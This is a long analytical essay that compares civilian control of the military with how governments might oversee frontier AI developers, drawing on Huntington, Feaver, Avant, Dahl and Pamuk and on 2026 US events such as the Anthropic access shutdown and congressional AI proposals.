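# Civilian control of the military as a model for governing frontier AI developers

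## What is civilian control, and why compare AI developers with soldiers?

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected or politically accountable officials, not the armed forces, have the final say on military policy. Democracies generally follow this rule, which requires officials to direct people who know far more about war than they do and whose work they can only partly judge.

Governments now have a similar problem with developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model can do and what went wrong in testing. Officials know a good deal less, and much of what they know comes from the developer. Political scientists have argued about the military problem since the 1950s, and some of their answers may apply to AI developers. But some differences between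 AI companies and armies are large enough that the comparison could mislead.

### Control, delegation and the expertise gap

In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article that the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn find the principle of civilian control in how the US Constitution divides powers and places civilians at the top of the chain of command. The Constitution never uses the term itself. Feaver and Kohn also note that the US military has never seriously attempted a coup, yet almost every secretary of defense since James Forrestal in the 1940s has come into office worried that the military gained too much influence under his predecessor.

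That worry makes sense if control means more than the absence of a coup. Risa Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, argues that open disobedience is rare in democracies and that control is better understood as a process in which elected leaders and their staffs routinely examine what the military plans and does. In the United States, both houses of Congress have armed services committees that call generals and civilian Pentagon leaders to testify, and that do much of their work in private. On this account, an army could carry out every order and still be under weak control if nobody outside it examined what it did between orders. Likewise, an AI developer could break no laws and still be under weak control if its country has few AI laws.

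Theorists describe the relationship in terms of principal and agent. The principal is the party that delegates a task, and the agent is the party that carries it out, with interests and information of its own. Someone who leaves a car at a garage is a principal; the mechanic, who knows whether the brakes really need replacing and earns money if they do, is an agent. In a democracy the delegation runs in a chain. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* sets it out: the public delegates governing to the government, which delegates the job of providing security to the military. So a secretary of defense is an agent of the voters and a principal to the officers. (AI companies also use "agent" for a program that carries out tasks on its own. In this comparison the agent is the company.)

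The expertise gap is the difference between what the agent knows about the work and what the principal can judge for itself. Feaver and Kohn give the example of a civilian who suggests keeping an aircraft carrier group off some coast indefinitely to help the diplomats. Naval officers know how that would affect supplies and the navy's later operations, and the president ought to hear this before deciding. Expert advice may not settle the matter, though. In 2006, distinguished military professionals gave George W. Bush conflicting advice on whether to send the "surge" of extra troops to Iraq. Civilians can study the subject, but Brooks notes that officers return to formal education at set points in their careers and civilians have no equivalent. Even civilians who once served have only a limited view of the work, from one period.

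One example from AI is DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale, a private AI company, published it through a partnership with CAISSI, the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Officials can use outside help without losing control, but an official who could not have written the test may also struggle to tell a good test from a bad one, and would then have to trust outsiders about the test instead of about the model.

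### The civil-military puzzle

Societies keep armies to protect them from enemies, but an army strong enough to do that is also strong enough to defy the society it protects. Feaver calls this the civil-military "problematique". Civilian officials want a military that can do whatever they ask but does only what they authorize.

It would be easy to make a military either subordinate or effective if the other didn't matter. A government could make itself safe from its generals by keeping them weak, and then lose the next war. Thomas Bruneau and Aurel Croissant hold that a military has to be both, and they open *Civil-Military Relations* with a chapter subtitled "Why Control Is Not Enough". India is an example of control at the expense of effectiveness. Brooks, drawing on work by Anit Mukherjee, describes civil servants there who are firmly in charge but tend to discount what officers tell them,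 which harms procurement, military education and defence planning.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev question the puzzle as stated. In their formal model, soldiers considering a coup would have to overthrow the government and then defeat whatever enemy the state was facing. A stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive, so the threat that calls for a strong army also helps keep it loyal. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver judged his own original account "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" and urged scholars to pay more attention to the norms that build everyday trust between officers and officials.

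In the AI case, the puzzle is that a capable developer can withhold something the state has come to rely on, or release something the state would rather it had kept back. This has little to do with coups, since no developer can march on a capital. On withholding, Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a military may see a supplier that reserves the right to suspend its service in a crisis as a weak point in its operations, however principled the supplier's reasons.

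The second worry came up in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no technical means of sorting its customers by nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone. This suggests that the US government has plenty of power to make a developer stop, but it is less clear that the government knows when to use that power. Anthropic objected that the order lacked adequate technical justification, and the government lifted it within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and early government access to its future models.

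### The parties in December 2026

Fried names four American developers whose decisions now bear on national security: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. At least seven Chinese developers also have strong systems, many of them free for anyone to download, and US officials have no authority over those companies. Donald Trump's administration would rather work with developers than regulate them, as Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 when the White House unveiled an executive order and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and the government's AI testing center is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence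 (CAISSI). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads a Super Intelligence Force whose members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Pentagon buys AI, and the Commerce Department can restrict its export. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), found that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed news of a plan to move three of its senior people to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).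 Some critics expect politics to influence the center's findings, while others think that being close to the president could bring it money.

Congress has passed little AI legislation. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to his party's leaders that the Senate was acting too slowly, and proposed a select committee with the resources to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants a joint committee of both houses and mandatory independent evaluation of the leading developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader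 battle*). Either committee would bring Congress closer to the routine scrutiny it already gives the armed forces. Courts can rule on disputes between developers and the executive. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a judge in San Francisco blocked the label in March 2026, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label. US states can also pass their own AI laws, and their attorneys general can sue.

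The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act, which binds American developers that offer their models in Europe. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator. Despite their legal authority, European officials depend on American products. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became unavailable in June, Fried reports, a French government advisory council said the "kill switch" that people had been warning about had materialized.

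### Soldiers and developers side by side

| | Soldiers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The state | A private company |
| Ownership | The state owns the bases and the weapons | Investors own the company, and the company owns its models |
| Source of pay | Taxes, through a budget the legislature votes | Customers and investors, with government contracts as one source among several |
| Freedom to quit | An officer can ask to resign or retire; the force as a whole cannot stop serving | Staff can leave for a rival; the company can turn down a contract |
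| Competition | No rival supplier of national defence, though the services compete for money | Several rivals at home and more in China |
| Duty of obedience | An oath to the Constitution and a duty to follow lawful orders | A duty to keep the law and honor contracts |
| Possession of force | Troops and weapons | No troops; some models can find and exploit flaws in software |
| Governments served | One | Many, along with private customers around the world |

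Soldiers' duty to obey civilians is less simple than it looks. The National Defense University tells officers that their oath, unlike that of enlisted troops, does not mention obeying orders. They are presumed to owe obedience because the president is commander in chief. The university then asks them what they would do about an order that is lawful but unwise, and what they would do if Congress, the president and the courts, all parts of the same government, disagreed about who had authority over them.

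A legislature that pays for the whole army can control it by withholding money, but a government has less financial leverage over an AI developer with many other customers. Competition might make up for this, since a president can buy from a second AI company but cannot hire a second navy. It could also make the problem worse. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued at the Vatican in May 2026 that developers alone cannot settle the ethical limits of their own systems, because competitive and financial incentives shape the technology. If McMahon and Slantchev are right that an outside enemy keeps soldiers loyal, Chinese competition might draw American developers closer to their government. It might also make the government reluctant to press companies it is counting on to win.

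Samuel Huntington, who wrote the classic theory of civilian control in the 1950s, thought officers would stay obedient if officials left them autonomy in their own field. Feaver later modelled when an agent will disobey instructions. Both were writing about soldiers in a chain of command. Does either theory still apply when the agent can quit? And whose instructions should a company follow when the US government and the European Union want different things from it?

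It is not obvious that governments are the developers' principals. No legislature delegated the building of powerful AI to these companies, and the money came from investors and customers. A government is a principal in the ordinary sense when it buys from a developer, as the Pentagon did in 2025 when it put Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Johansen and Kruck have applied theories of control to private experts in military AI, asking how much expertise governments give up in exchange for control. Outside military work, the relationship is less clear. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary accord, which looks like delegating a public task to them. As of early November, according to the report on ABC News, his administration had not said how it would check whether they were policing themselves.

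## Why should officials who know less have the final say, and which officials?

Generals know more about war than presidents do, and a developer's engineers know more about its models than any official in Washington or Brussels. Democratic theory puts the officials in charge anyway. In a line that *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes, civilians are "still rightfully in charge" even when they are less expert. The argument for this has three premises:

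1. How much risk a public should bear is partly a question of value.
2. Technical knowledge gives nobody special authority over questions of value.
3. The people who bear the risk have the right to decide, through representatives they can remove.

If all three hold, officials decide, and their decision stands even when the experts' judgement was better. This requires telling questions of value from questions of fact and establishing which officials speak for the people at risk, both of which are hard.

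### The right to be wrong

The principle that civilians have the final say even when officers know more is usually called the "right to be wrong," Feaver's phrase. He defended it in a 1996 conference paper in Chicago, and he and Kohn later explained it to senior officers in an article that the National Defense University gives them. They write that civilian authority comes from the electorate, which can choose politicians and "unchoose" them. If a president chooses a legal course that officers think is too risky, the officers carry it out, and voters decide whether to punish the president.

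Civilian officials' right to the final say includes the right to decide which options are considered. A president may ask for a workable plan for an option that the generals think foolish, if only to see how hard it would be. Officers who quietly leave that option off the list are making a decision that belongs to the president. Their duty is to object fully and in private while an objection can still change something.

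General David Petraeus, for example, offered President Barack Obama a range of options for Afghanistan, according to a commentary carried by WVIA (2011), a public broadcaster in Pennsylvania. They included some that the military did not want to carry out, and came with its judgement of how risky each was. Obama chose one that the military considered high-risk. The officers' job was to estimate the danger on the battlefield, and Obama's was to weigh it against every other danger the country faced.

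Having this right is different from using it well. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, went back over the Iraq surge, which George W. Bush's key commanders had advised against. Had Bush deferred to them, there would have been no surge. Had he simply overruled them, Feaver thinks, the generals might have revolted and the plan might have lost its political support at home. Bush took a course between the two, and Feaver judges that it worked better than either. (Feaver had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, so he is not a neutral witness.)

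If officials had the same right to be wrong when governing a developer, they could set a limit on a model, or decline to set one, even if the company's engineers were sure the decision was wrong. That right would not by itself oblige the company to build whatever officials asked for. A company is outside the chain of command, which is why the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was so hard to settle by analogy with soldiers.

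### Value judgements inside technical advice

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued that technical knowledge alone can't determine how much risk to accept. He discussed this in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* and in a lecture drawn from it that he gave in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He used a puzzle from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so epidemiology can't show which is better, and the choice depends on how one feels about gambling with lives.

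Most people in the experiments chose to save 200 people for certain rather than gamble on saving more. When the experimenters described the same programmes in different but logically equivalent words, most people took the gamble. Expertise did not prevent this, since sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones.

In Dahl's harsher nuclear version, one strategy is more likely to prevent a nuclear war, but if it fails nearly every American dies. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war is *p* under the first strategy and *q* under the second, expected deaths are equal when *q* is four times *p*. Specialists might try to estimate *p* and *q*, though Dahl doubted that anyone could do much better than guess. Even with perfect estimates, a person who thinks the country's survival matters in addition to the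 number of deaths could reasonably choose the second strategy when *q* is five times *p*. Someone who only counts deaths would choose the first, and a physicist has no special standing to settle that disagreement.

Zeynep Pamuk, the political theorist who wrote *Politics and Expertise*, thinks the division of labor in which experts supply the probabilities and officials supply the weights already fails within the experts' advice. Her article *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) describes several ways this happens.

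No number of observations can prove a general claim, so an adviser has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. Early in 2020, scientists did not know whether COVID-19 spread through fine airborne particles or from people without symptoms. Overstating the value of masks might leave health workers short of them, while understating it might lead more people to catch the disease. The leading US advisers weighed these risks themselves and told the public that masks were unnecessary, without mentioning the uncertainty or that they had weighed the risks. When they reversed their advice in April, the new message did not gain lasting acceptance.

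An adviser's choice of words can also carry a value judgment. An adviser who reports that acid rain has "damaged" a lake is both describing a change and calling it bad. Leaving a risk out of a summary because it seems too unlikely is another judgment, and it keeps officials from weighing that risk themselves. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 lives adds as much to expected deaths as the certain loss of ten, and an official who especially fears disasters would give it more weight than the ten certain deaths.

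Pamuk thinks advisers could remove some of the value judgments from their advice, but that doing so would make it less useful. A minister given only a list of chemical changes in a lake, for example, could not tell from it whether anybody should worry. Making advice more useful, in turn, tends to make it less neutral.

This does little to support rule by experts. If value judgements run all through technical advice, accountable people have more to decide than the three premises suggest. But it does weaken the official's position in practice, because an official who takes the experts' findings and adds only the values has already accepted many of the experts' values. A developer that calls a model "safe to release" has decided how much evidence to demand and which mistake would be worse. Unlike the independent scientists on Pamuk's committees, the developer also makes money if it judges the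 model safe.

Her main remedy is for advisory committees to publish written dissents, as US Supreme Court justices do. The swine flu scare of 1976 is a good example of why. The director of the Centers for Disease Control telephoned the members of his advisory committee, found none who would oppose vaccinating the whole country, and sent the recommendation to President Gerald Ford. Forty million people got the vaccine, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. Several committee members later said they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but policymakers had seen only the committee's agreement.

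Openness worked better in 2020, when the same committee proposed putting essential workers ahead of older people for COVID-19 vaccines, citing social justice. It called the difference in expected deaths "minimal". Its meetings and data were public, so critics could show that the difference amounted to thousands of lives, and the committee soon moved people over 75 up the list.

Pamuk's book also proposes a "science court", in which a jury of citizens would give non-binding advice on a policy that involves a lot of science, such as whether to reintroduce wolves to Yellowstone (*Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, Oxford Political Review, 2024).

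Officials may resent experts' dissents or use them selectively. *Judging the Science*, a review of Pamuk's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a committee of engineers that decided it wasn't qualified to make the final decision and enraged Napoleon by giving him conflicting majority and minority opinions. A modern politician might instead welcome the disagreement and pick whichever opinion suited. Pamuk admits that she cannot fully refute this worry, because committees so rarely publish dissents that there is little evidence either way. She replies that the worry assumes the worst of politicians and the best of scientists, and for committees her reply seems fair. But with AI, the most useful dissents would come from inside the developers, which have the least reason to publish them.

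### Errors that nobody can undo

It is easier to grant someone a right to be wrong if others can correct the mistake. Voters can remove a president who loses a war, but a nuclear war might leave no voters to do so.

Dahl chose nuclear weapons because he thought they were the best case for guardianship, a view he opposed. He used the term for rule by a minority with superior knowledge and "virtue", by which he meant the ability and will to pursue the public good. Plato and Confucius defended versions of it, and Lenin's theory of the vanguard party was another. Few subjects are as complicated as nuclear strategy, and none could kill so many people, so if competence ever justified taking a decision away from the public, it should do so here.

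Dahl thought it failed even here, partly for moral reasons. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops published a letter asking whether it could ever be right to start a nuclear war, to threaten one, or to retaliate against an enemy's cities after one's own had been destroyed. The few people who made nuclear policy had no special training in such moral questions, and Dahl suspected that the work made them less alert to them.

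Their technical record did not impress Dahl either. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics relying mainly on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile. As late as 1982, the warning center of North America's aerospace defense command had no reliable emergency power supply.

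Guardians would also be very hard to remove. People in a democracy can take back the power they delegate, but people living under guardians could do so only by revolution. Dahl added that nobody had found a satisfactory way to select guardians, or to dismiss those who turned out badly.

His last argument is the weakest for the subject he chose. He wrote that democracies make mistakes but can learn from them, and that a people whose guardians protect it from its own errors will never develop the capacity to judge. This is convincing for taxes and schools, but not for decisions where a mistake could kill the people who are supposed to learn from it.

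Dahl's better reply is that guardians can make permanent mistakes too. Every kind of government runs that risk, and in his view undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century. Experts' errors over nuclear weapons also tend to stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues on principle that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential decision a state can take, so it would be odd to make that the one exception to the people's right to rule. It cites French nuclear testing in Polynesia as an example of what happens without accountability, since secrecy made it easier for the state to expose thousands of civilians to radiation.

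These replies are enough to answer the argument for guardianship, but they do not show that one elected person should be able to make the mistake alone, in a few minutes. Dahl quotes the official who looked after the "Football", the briefcase holding the president's nuclear codes, from Lyndon Johnson's time to Jimmy Carter's. The official said that no new president received more than one memo about its contents, and that none of them could open it. It is hard to defend a president's right to be wrong when the president barely knows what is in the case. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, argues that nuclear weapons conflict with democracy because of the secrecy around them, the power they concentrate in executives, and how little a public can agree about their use in advance. She concludes that nuclear strategy is not compatible enough with democracy on any account of what it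 requires. The nuclear case is therefore more of a warning than a model for governing AI.

Some AI decisions are easy to reverse. For example, the US government lifted its June order to Anthropic within weeks. But once a model has been released for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. This suggests that wrongly telling a developer to wait is safer than wrongly telling it to go ahead, though delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. Where a mistake would be permanent, it seems sensible to ask for the consent of more than one official and to give them time to think.

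### Two masters

The US Constitution already does something like this for the armed forces. The political scientist Deborah Avant answered the claim that civilians have a right to be wrong by pointing out that the framers worried about civilians being wrong and wanted to make it harder for a mistaken policy to go forward (in *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future*, edited by Vincent Davis, 1996). *Mightier Than the Sword* gives a similar account, in which the founders split control of the military among several civilian roles to constrain power-hungry civilians.

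The president and Congress share civilian control of the military, and they may disagree. Feaver and Kohn remind officers that Congress is a civilian master too, and suggest hanging a photograph of the Capitol dome beside the president's portrait. They describe the attitude of officers who resent oversight from outside the direct chain of command as "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian." Congressional committees make top officers promise under oath to give their personal opinion when asked, even about a policy the president has already chosen. Officers learn to use the president and Congress against each other.

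When a president and a legislature give one agent different instructions, theorists call them divided principals. Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) studies the effect by comparing the US Army in Vietnam with the British Army in the Boer War and in Malaya. Where one body holds all the power over an army, as in a parliamentary system, officers who ignore it have nobody else to appeal to, so they tend to anticipate what it wants. American officers who disagree with either the president or Congress can appeal to the other.

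Sometimes the military's civilian leaders disagree about goals. After the Civil War, Avant notes, military leaders sided with Congress because both wanted a more active reconstruction of the South. At other times civilian leaders agree on the goal but disagree about how to supervise the military. Many members of Congress shared John F. Kennedy's aims for the army but disliked how his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, oversaw it. The army used this disagreement to interpret for itself Kennedy's call for more preparation against guerrillas.

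Suppose the president thinks two weeks of government testing is enough before a developer releases a model, and Congress wants twelve. The developer prefers four, which is long enough to catch an embarrassing fault and short enough to beat its rivals. If the president and Congress both wanted twelve weeks, neither would support a developer that stopped at four. Because they disagree, the developer can test for four weeks and point out that this is twice what the president asked for. Congress could pass a bill requiring twelve, but the president would veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The developer therefore gets the four weeks it wanted. A developer that preferred one week would only have to move to two to satisfy the president.

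Now suppose each master can punish companies on its own. The president can cancel contracts with companies that dawdle, and Congress can rely on an existing law that fines companies that hurry. A company then no longer has a safe number of weeks to choose. Avant expects agents in this position to become cautious, taking small steps and protecting themselves against blame. She saw this in the 1990s, when civilians wanted military plans for operating in high-risk places without losing any lives and within a shrinking budget.

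If Congress alone has power over releases, the answer is twelve weeks whatever the president thinks. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found a similar case in the US Air Force, where she is an officer. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire its fleet of A-10 attack aircraft, which it estimated would save $4.2 billion through 2019. President Obama agreed, but members of Congress, many with Air Force bases in their states or districts, did not. Congress, which controlled the money, banned the retirement and was still renewing the ban eight years later. The Air Force gained no freedom from the disagreement between the president and Congress.

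In another of Harnly's cases, Congress repealed the law that barred women from flying combat aircraft in 1991, but it did not require the services to assign them to combat units, which left that decision to the executive branch. The Defense Department under George H. W. Bush kept them out, and the policy changed only when Bill Clinton ordered it. In the third case, the creation of the Space Force, the Air Force had been winning the argument until Donald Trump persuaded a reluctant Congress to side with him. Three cases from one service can't overturn Avant's theory, but they narrow it. An agent gains from a quarrel between its masters when both have power over the same decision, and gains much less when one of them can decide alone.

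### Which public does a developer answer to?

A developer in December 2026 faces both situations. On exports, Anthropic had no other master it could appeal to in time when the June order came, and it complied. Policy on testing is still unsettled, and Trump favors self-policing while Senator Van Hollen favors mandatory evaluation. A developer that dislikes outside testing has good reason to side with the president. One that already tests heavily might prefer a law, because the law would bind its rivals too. Harnly noticed a similar incentive in the Air Force: an agent whose preferred policy has won may want less freedom, so that nobody can reverse the policy later.

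States also pass AI laws, and a developer that dislikes one can ask Congress to override it. This gives the developer a reason to lobby in Washington even if it doesn't otherwise want federal rules. If running a separate version of a model for one state would cost too much, that state's rules may also shape the version everyone else gets.

No legislature has authority over both the United States and the European Union. If each sets a minimum, such as four weeks of testing in one and eight in the other, a developer can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. But if one government orders the developer to share something that the other orders it to withhold, it cannot obey both. The developer can then leave one of the markets, whereas an army cannot leave the authority of Congress.

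The third premise gives the decision to the people who bear the risk, but the people who bear the risk of a powerful model live in many countries. Europeans lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June on the order of a government they cannot remove. Americans have no vote over the European Commission, whose rules could change the models they use. Each public has a claim, and the argument for the right to be wrong offers no way to rank these claims.

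Within the United States, a better answer is to set limits on military AI in statute and published doctrine, as Castro (2026) argues in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, rather than in a private negotiation between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive. If a company gives up its safeguards under pressure over a contract, everyone will treat safeguards as negotiable. A law is public and voters can see who supported it, which fits the third premise well, since voters can hardly punish a mistake they never hear about. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* reaches a compatible view on different grounds. It holds that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can match, and that the Pentagon's claim to decide how it uses what it buys is defensible, for now, where the military answers to civilian democratic oversight.

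Both articles therefore rely on a Congress that has passed little AI legislation and would have to judge the technology while CAISSI's officials report informally to the White House. Avant addressed a similar problem when critics complained that generals in the 1990s were too reluctant to fight small wars. She thought the reluctance reflected disagreement among civilians, and that discouraging the generals' advice would not resolve it. Once civilians settled on using force in Haiti and Bosnia, they used it despite the military's reservations. A developer that follows its own preferences while the president and Congress disagree is behaving much as her theory predicts, and punishing it would not settle how many weeks it should spend on testing.

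## Can developers be left to police themselves as a profession?

While the president and Congress disagree about how to supervise developers, the developers mostly supervise themselves. The best-known argument for leaving experts alone in their own field is in the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which still frames most debate about civilian control. Huntington thought that an army would fight better and be more obedient if officials let officers run military affairs. His argument depends on officers belonging to a profession, so it applies to developers only if AI development is a profession too.

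### Huntington's bargain

Huntington thought three things made an occupation a profession. The first is expertise, which takes years of study and rests on general knowledge as well as practice. An officer's expertise is what Huntington, borrowing from Harold Lasswell, called the management of violence: planning, organizing and directing a force whose job is to fight. The second is a responsibility to use that expertise for society, so professionals can't simply sell it to the highest bidder. An officer's client is the state, as a doctor's is the patient. The third is a corporate identity. Members see themselves as a body apart from laymen, with their own schools, entry requirements and standards of conduct. Huntington counted only officers as military professionals, because he thought enlisted soldiers practised a trade.

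For most of history, governments used what Huntington called subjective control. They kept soldiers obedient by tying them to the interests or values of some civilian group, as when European ministers and officers both came from the aristocracy. Huntington objected that civilians are never a single group. A king, class or party that controls the army this way gains power over its civilian rivals, which gives them a reason to fight for control of the army.

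Under objective control, officials decide foreign and military policy and let officers run military affairs within it. In return, officers stay out of politics. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas suit African armies, quotes Huntington's 1995 summary of this bargain. In it, officers recognize the limits of their competence and accept the authority of political leaders, and the leaders accept that officers have a field of their own. Huntington thought each side would then meddle very little in the other's affairs.

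Huntington argued that letting officers run their own profession makes them obey civilians rather than try to rule them. In his view, war had become too complicated for anyone to master along with politics, so serious officers specialize in war and learn that deciding its purpose is outside their expertise. Their profession promotes them on merit, so they don't need a patron in a political party. They also value obedience for military reasons, since a force that debates its orders tends to lose. Such an officer corps, he wrote, "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority (quoted in Owens 2003, *Civilian Rumsfeld*). If politicians instead choose generals for their loyalty or dictate their tactics, officers have to play politics to protect themselves.

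This theory is appealing to officials who know much less than the experts they oversee. The officials would not have to understand the work in detail or watch it closely. They could set policy, leave the rest to the experts, and rely on the experts' professional pride in place of supervision.

### Professional pride and politics

Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, thought professional pride could instead draw officers into politics. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), he argued that officers may come to see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government in office, and then feel entitled to judge whether the government serves the nation well. They may decide that only they are competent to settle the army's size and weapons, which soon involves them in budgets and industry. They may also resent being used as police against the government's opponents at home. The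 German and Japanese officer corps of the early twentieth century were highly trained and proud of it, and both interfered heavily in politics.

Huntington's theory can't explain why armies obey if obedience is part of its definition of a professional. A defender could then say that officers who interfere in politics have stopped being professional, so no disobedient army could count against the theory. Finer thought professional officers stay out of politics when they also believe in civilian supremacy, and that professional training doesn't guarantee this belief.

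Developers can easily acquire the first of Finer's motives. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A company that sincerely believes this ranks its client, humanity, above any government, and no elected official can speak for humanity.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that officers could keep out of politics. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that war and peace were getting harder to tell apart, and that armies were becoming "constabulary" forces that used limited force to keep order between states. Officers doing that work make political judgements constantly, so Janowitz wanted them to understand politics and absorb many of their society's values. Huntington, however, feared that liberal values would weaken an army, and argued that American security in the Cold War required the whole country to become more conservative.

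Developers look more like Janowitz's soldiers than Huntington's. An engineer who decides how a widely used chatbot answers questions about abortion or an election is doing political work, even if the engineer doesn't see it that way. Janowitz's remedy is shared values, but *Agency Theory* points out that he, like Huntington, ultimately relied on officers choosing to submit. Huntington expected them to submit because civilians left them alone, and Janowitz because they agreed with civilians. Neither man gave officials many ways to respond if officers refused.

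### Control without the bargain

Feaver tested Huntington's theory against the Cold War in *Armed Servants* (2003). The theory implied that the United States had to give its officers autonomy to come through a long confrontation safely. By many of Huntington's own indicators, it did not give them that autonomy. According to Owens's summary, Feaver found that officers became more civilian in outlook and more political, and civilian officials habitually intruded on military matters, yet the country prevailed with civilian control intact. Feaver credits close supervision and officers' fear of punishment, both central to the formal model in the same book.

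The Cold War shows that Huntington's prescription wasn't necessary, but it doesn't prove that the prescription fails. It still weakens the case for self-government a good deal, because the army survived the intrusive officials who Huntington had warned would ruin it.

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, studied four civilians who led their countries in wartime: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. All four broke Huntington's bargain by questioning their commanders about operations and weapons as well as policy, and they persisted until they got an answer they could believe. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the final word. Many American officers took the opposite lesson from Vietnam because they thought civilian meddling had lost the war, but Owens blames the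 loss on bad policy and strategy.

Cohen picked four exceptional leaders, all on the winning side. Other leaders have meddled and lost, and a habit that worked for Churchill might be dangerous in an average minister. But Cohen's leaders had to learn about war, and they treated its difficulty as a reason to study it. Lincoln borrowed books on strategy from the Library of Congress and spent hours in the War Department's telegraph office reading messages from the front. Trump seems to draw a different conclusion about AI. In September 2026, he praised developers' self-policing and told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

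In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks argued that officers who take Huntington's ideals to heart and think of themselves as above politics can fail to notice when they are acting politically. They may treat a civilian's question about operations as an intrusion. They may also leave the political side of war to others, and so win battles that serve no useful purpose. The autonomy Huntington recommended can therefore weaken both civilian control and military effectiveness, which he wanted it to secure.

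Professional armies have not been especially good at correcting themselves either. In her article on democracies, Brooks writes that militaries' record of handling problems such as sexual assault by themselves is "not always encouraging". American experience suggests that the armed forces are less likely to make disruptive reforms without civilian direction, and that politicians often need public pressure before they provide it. So even if AI development were a profession in Huntington's full sense, officials would have good reason to examine how it runs itself.

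### Is AI development a profession?

Professions are made up of individuals, and developers are companies, so the fair comparison is with the researchers and engineers who build the models. Doctors who work for a hospital chain, for example, belong to a profession and owe patients duties that the chain cannot cancel.

| | Doctors in the US | US military officers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
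| Shared training | Medical school, then supervised residency | A service academy or other officer course, then staff and war colleges | Often a doctorate, in one of several sciences; no common curriculum |
| Licence | A state licence; practising without one is a crime | A commission from the president | None |
| Enforceable code | Standards that state medical boards enforce | Military law | Company policies and voluntary codes |
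| Power to expel | A board can revoke the licence | A court-martial can dismiss an officer | An employer can fire someone, and a rival can hire them |
| Client | The patient | The state | The employer |

AI researchers have expertise. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but standout researchers still earned $5 million a year or more. That scarcity partly reflects the lack of a shared body of knowledge like medicine's, which journals publish and every doctor learns. AI developers keep much of their most valuable knowledge secret from one another.

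The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it. A doctor who loses a licence loses the right to practise, but nobody needs to be a member of the association to train a model, so an expelled researcher could keep working.

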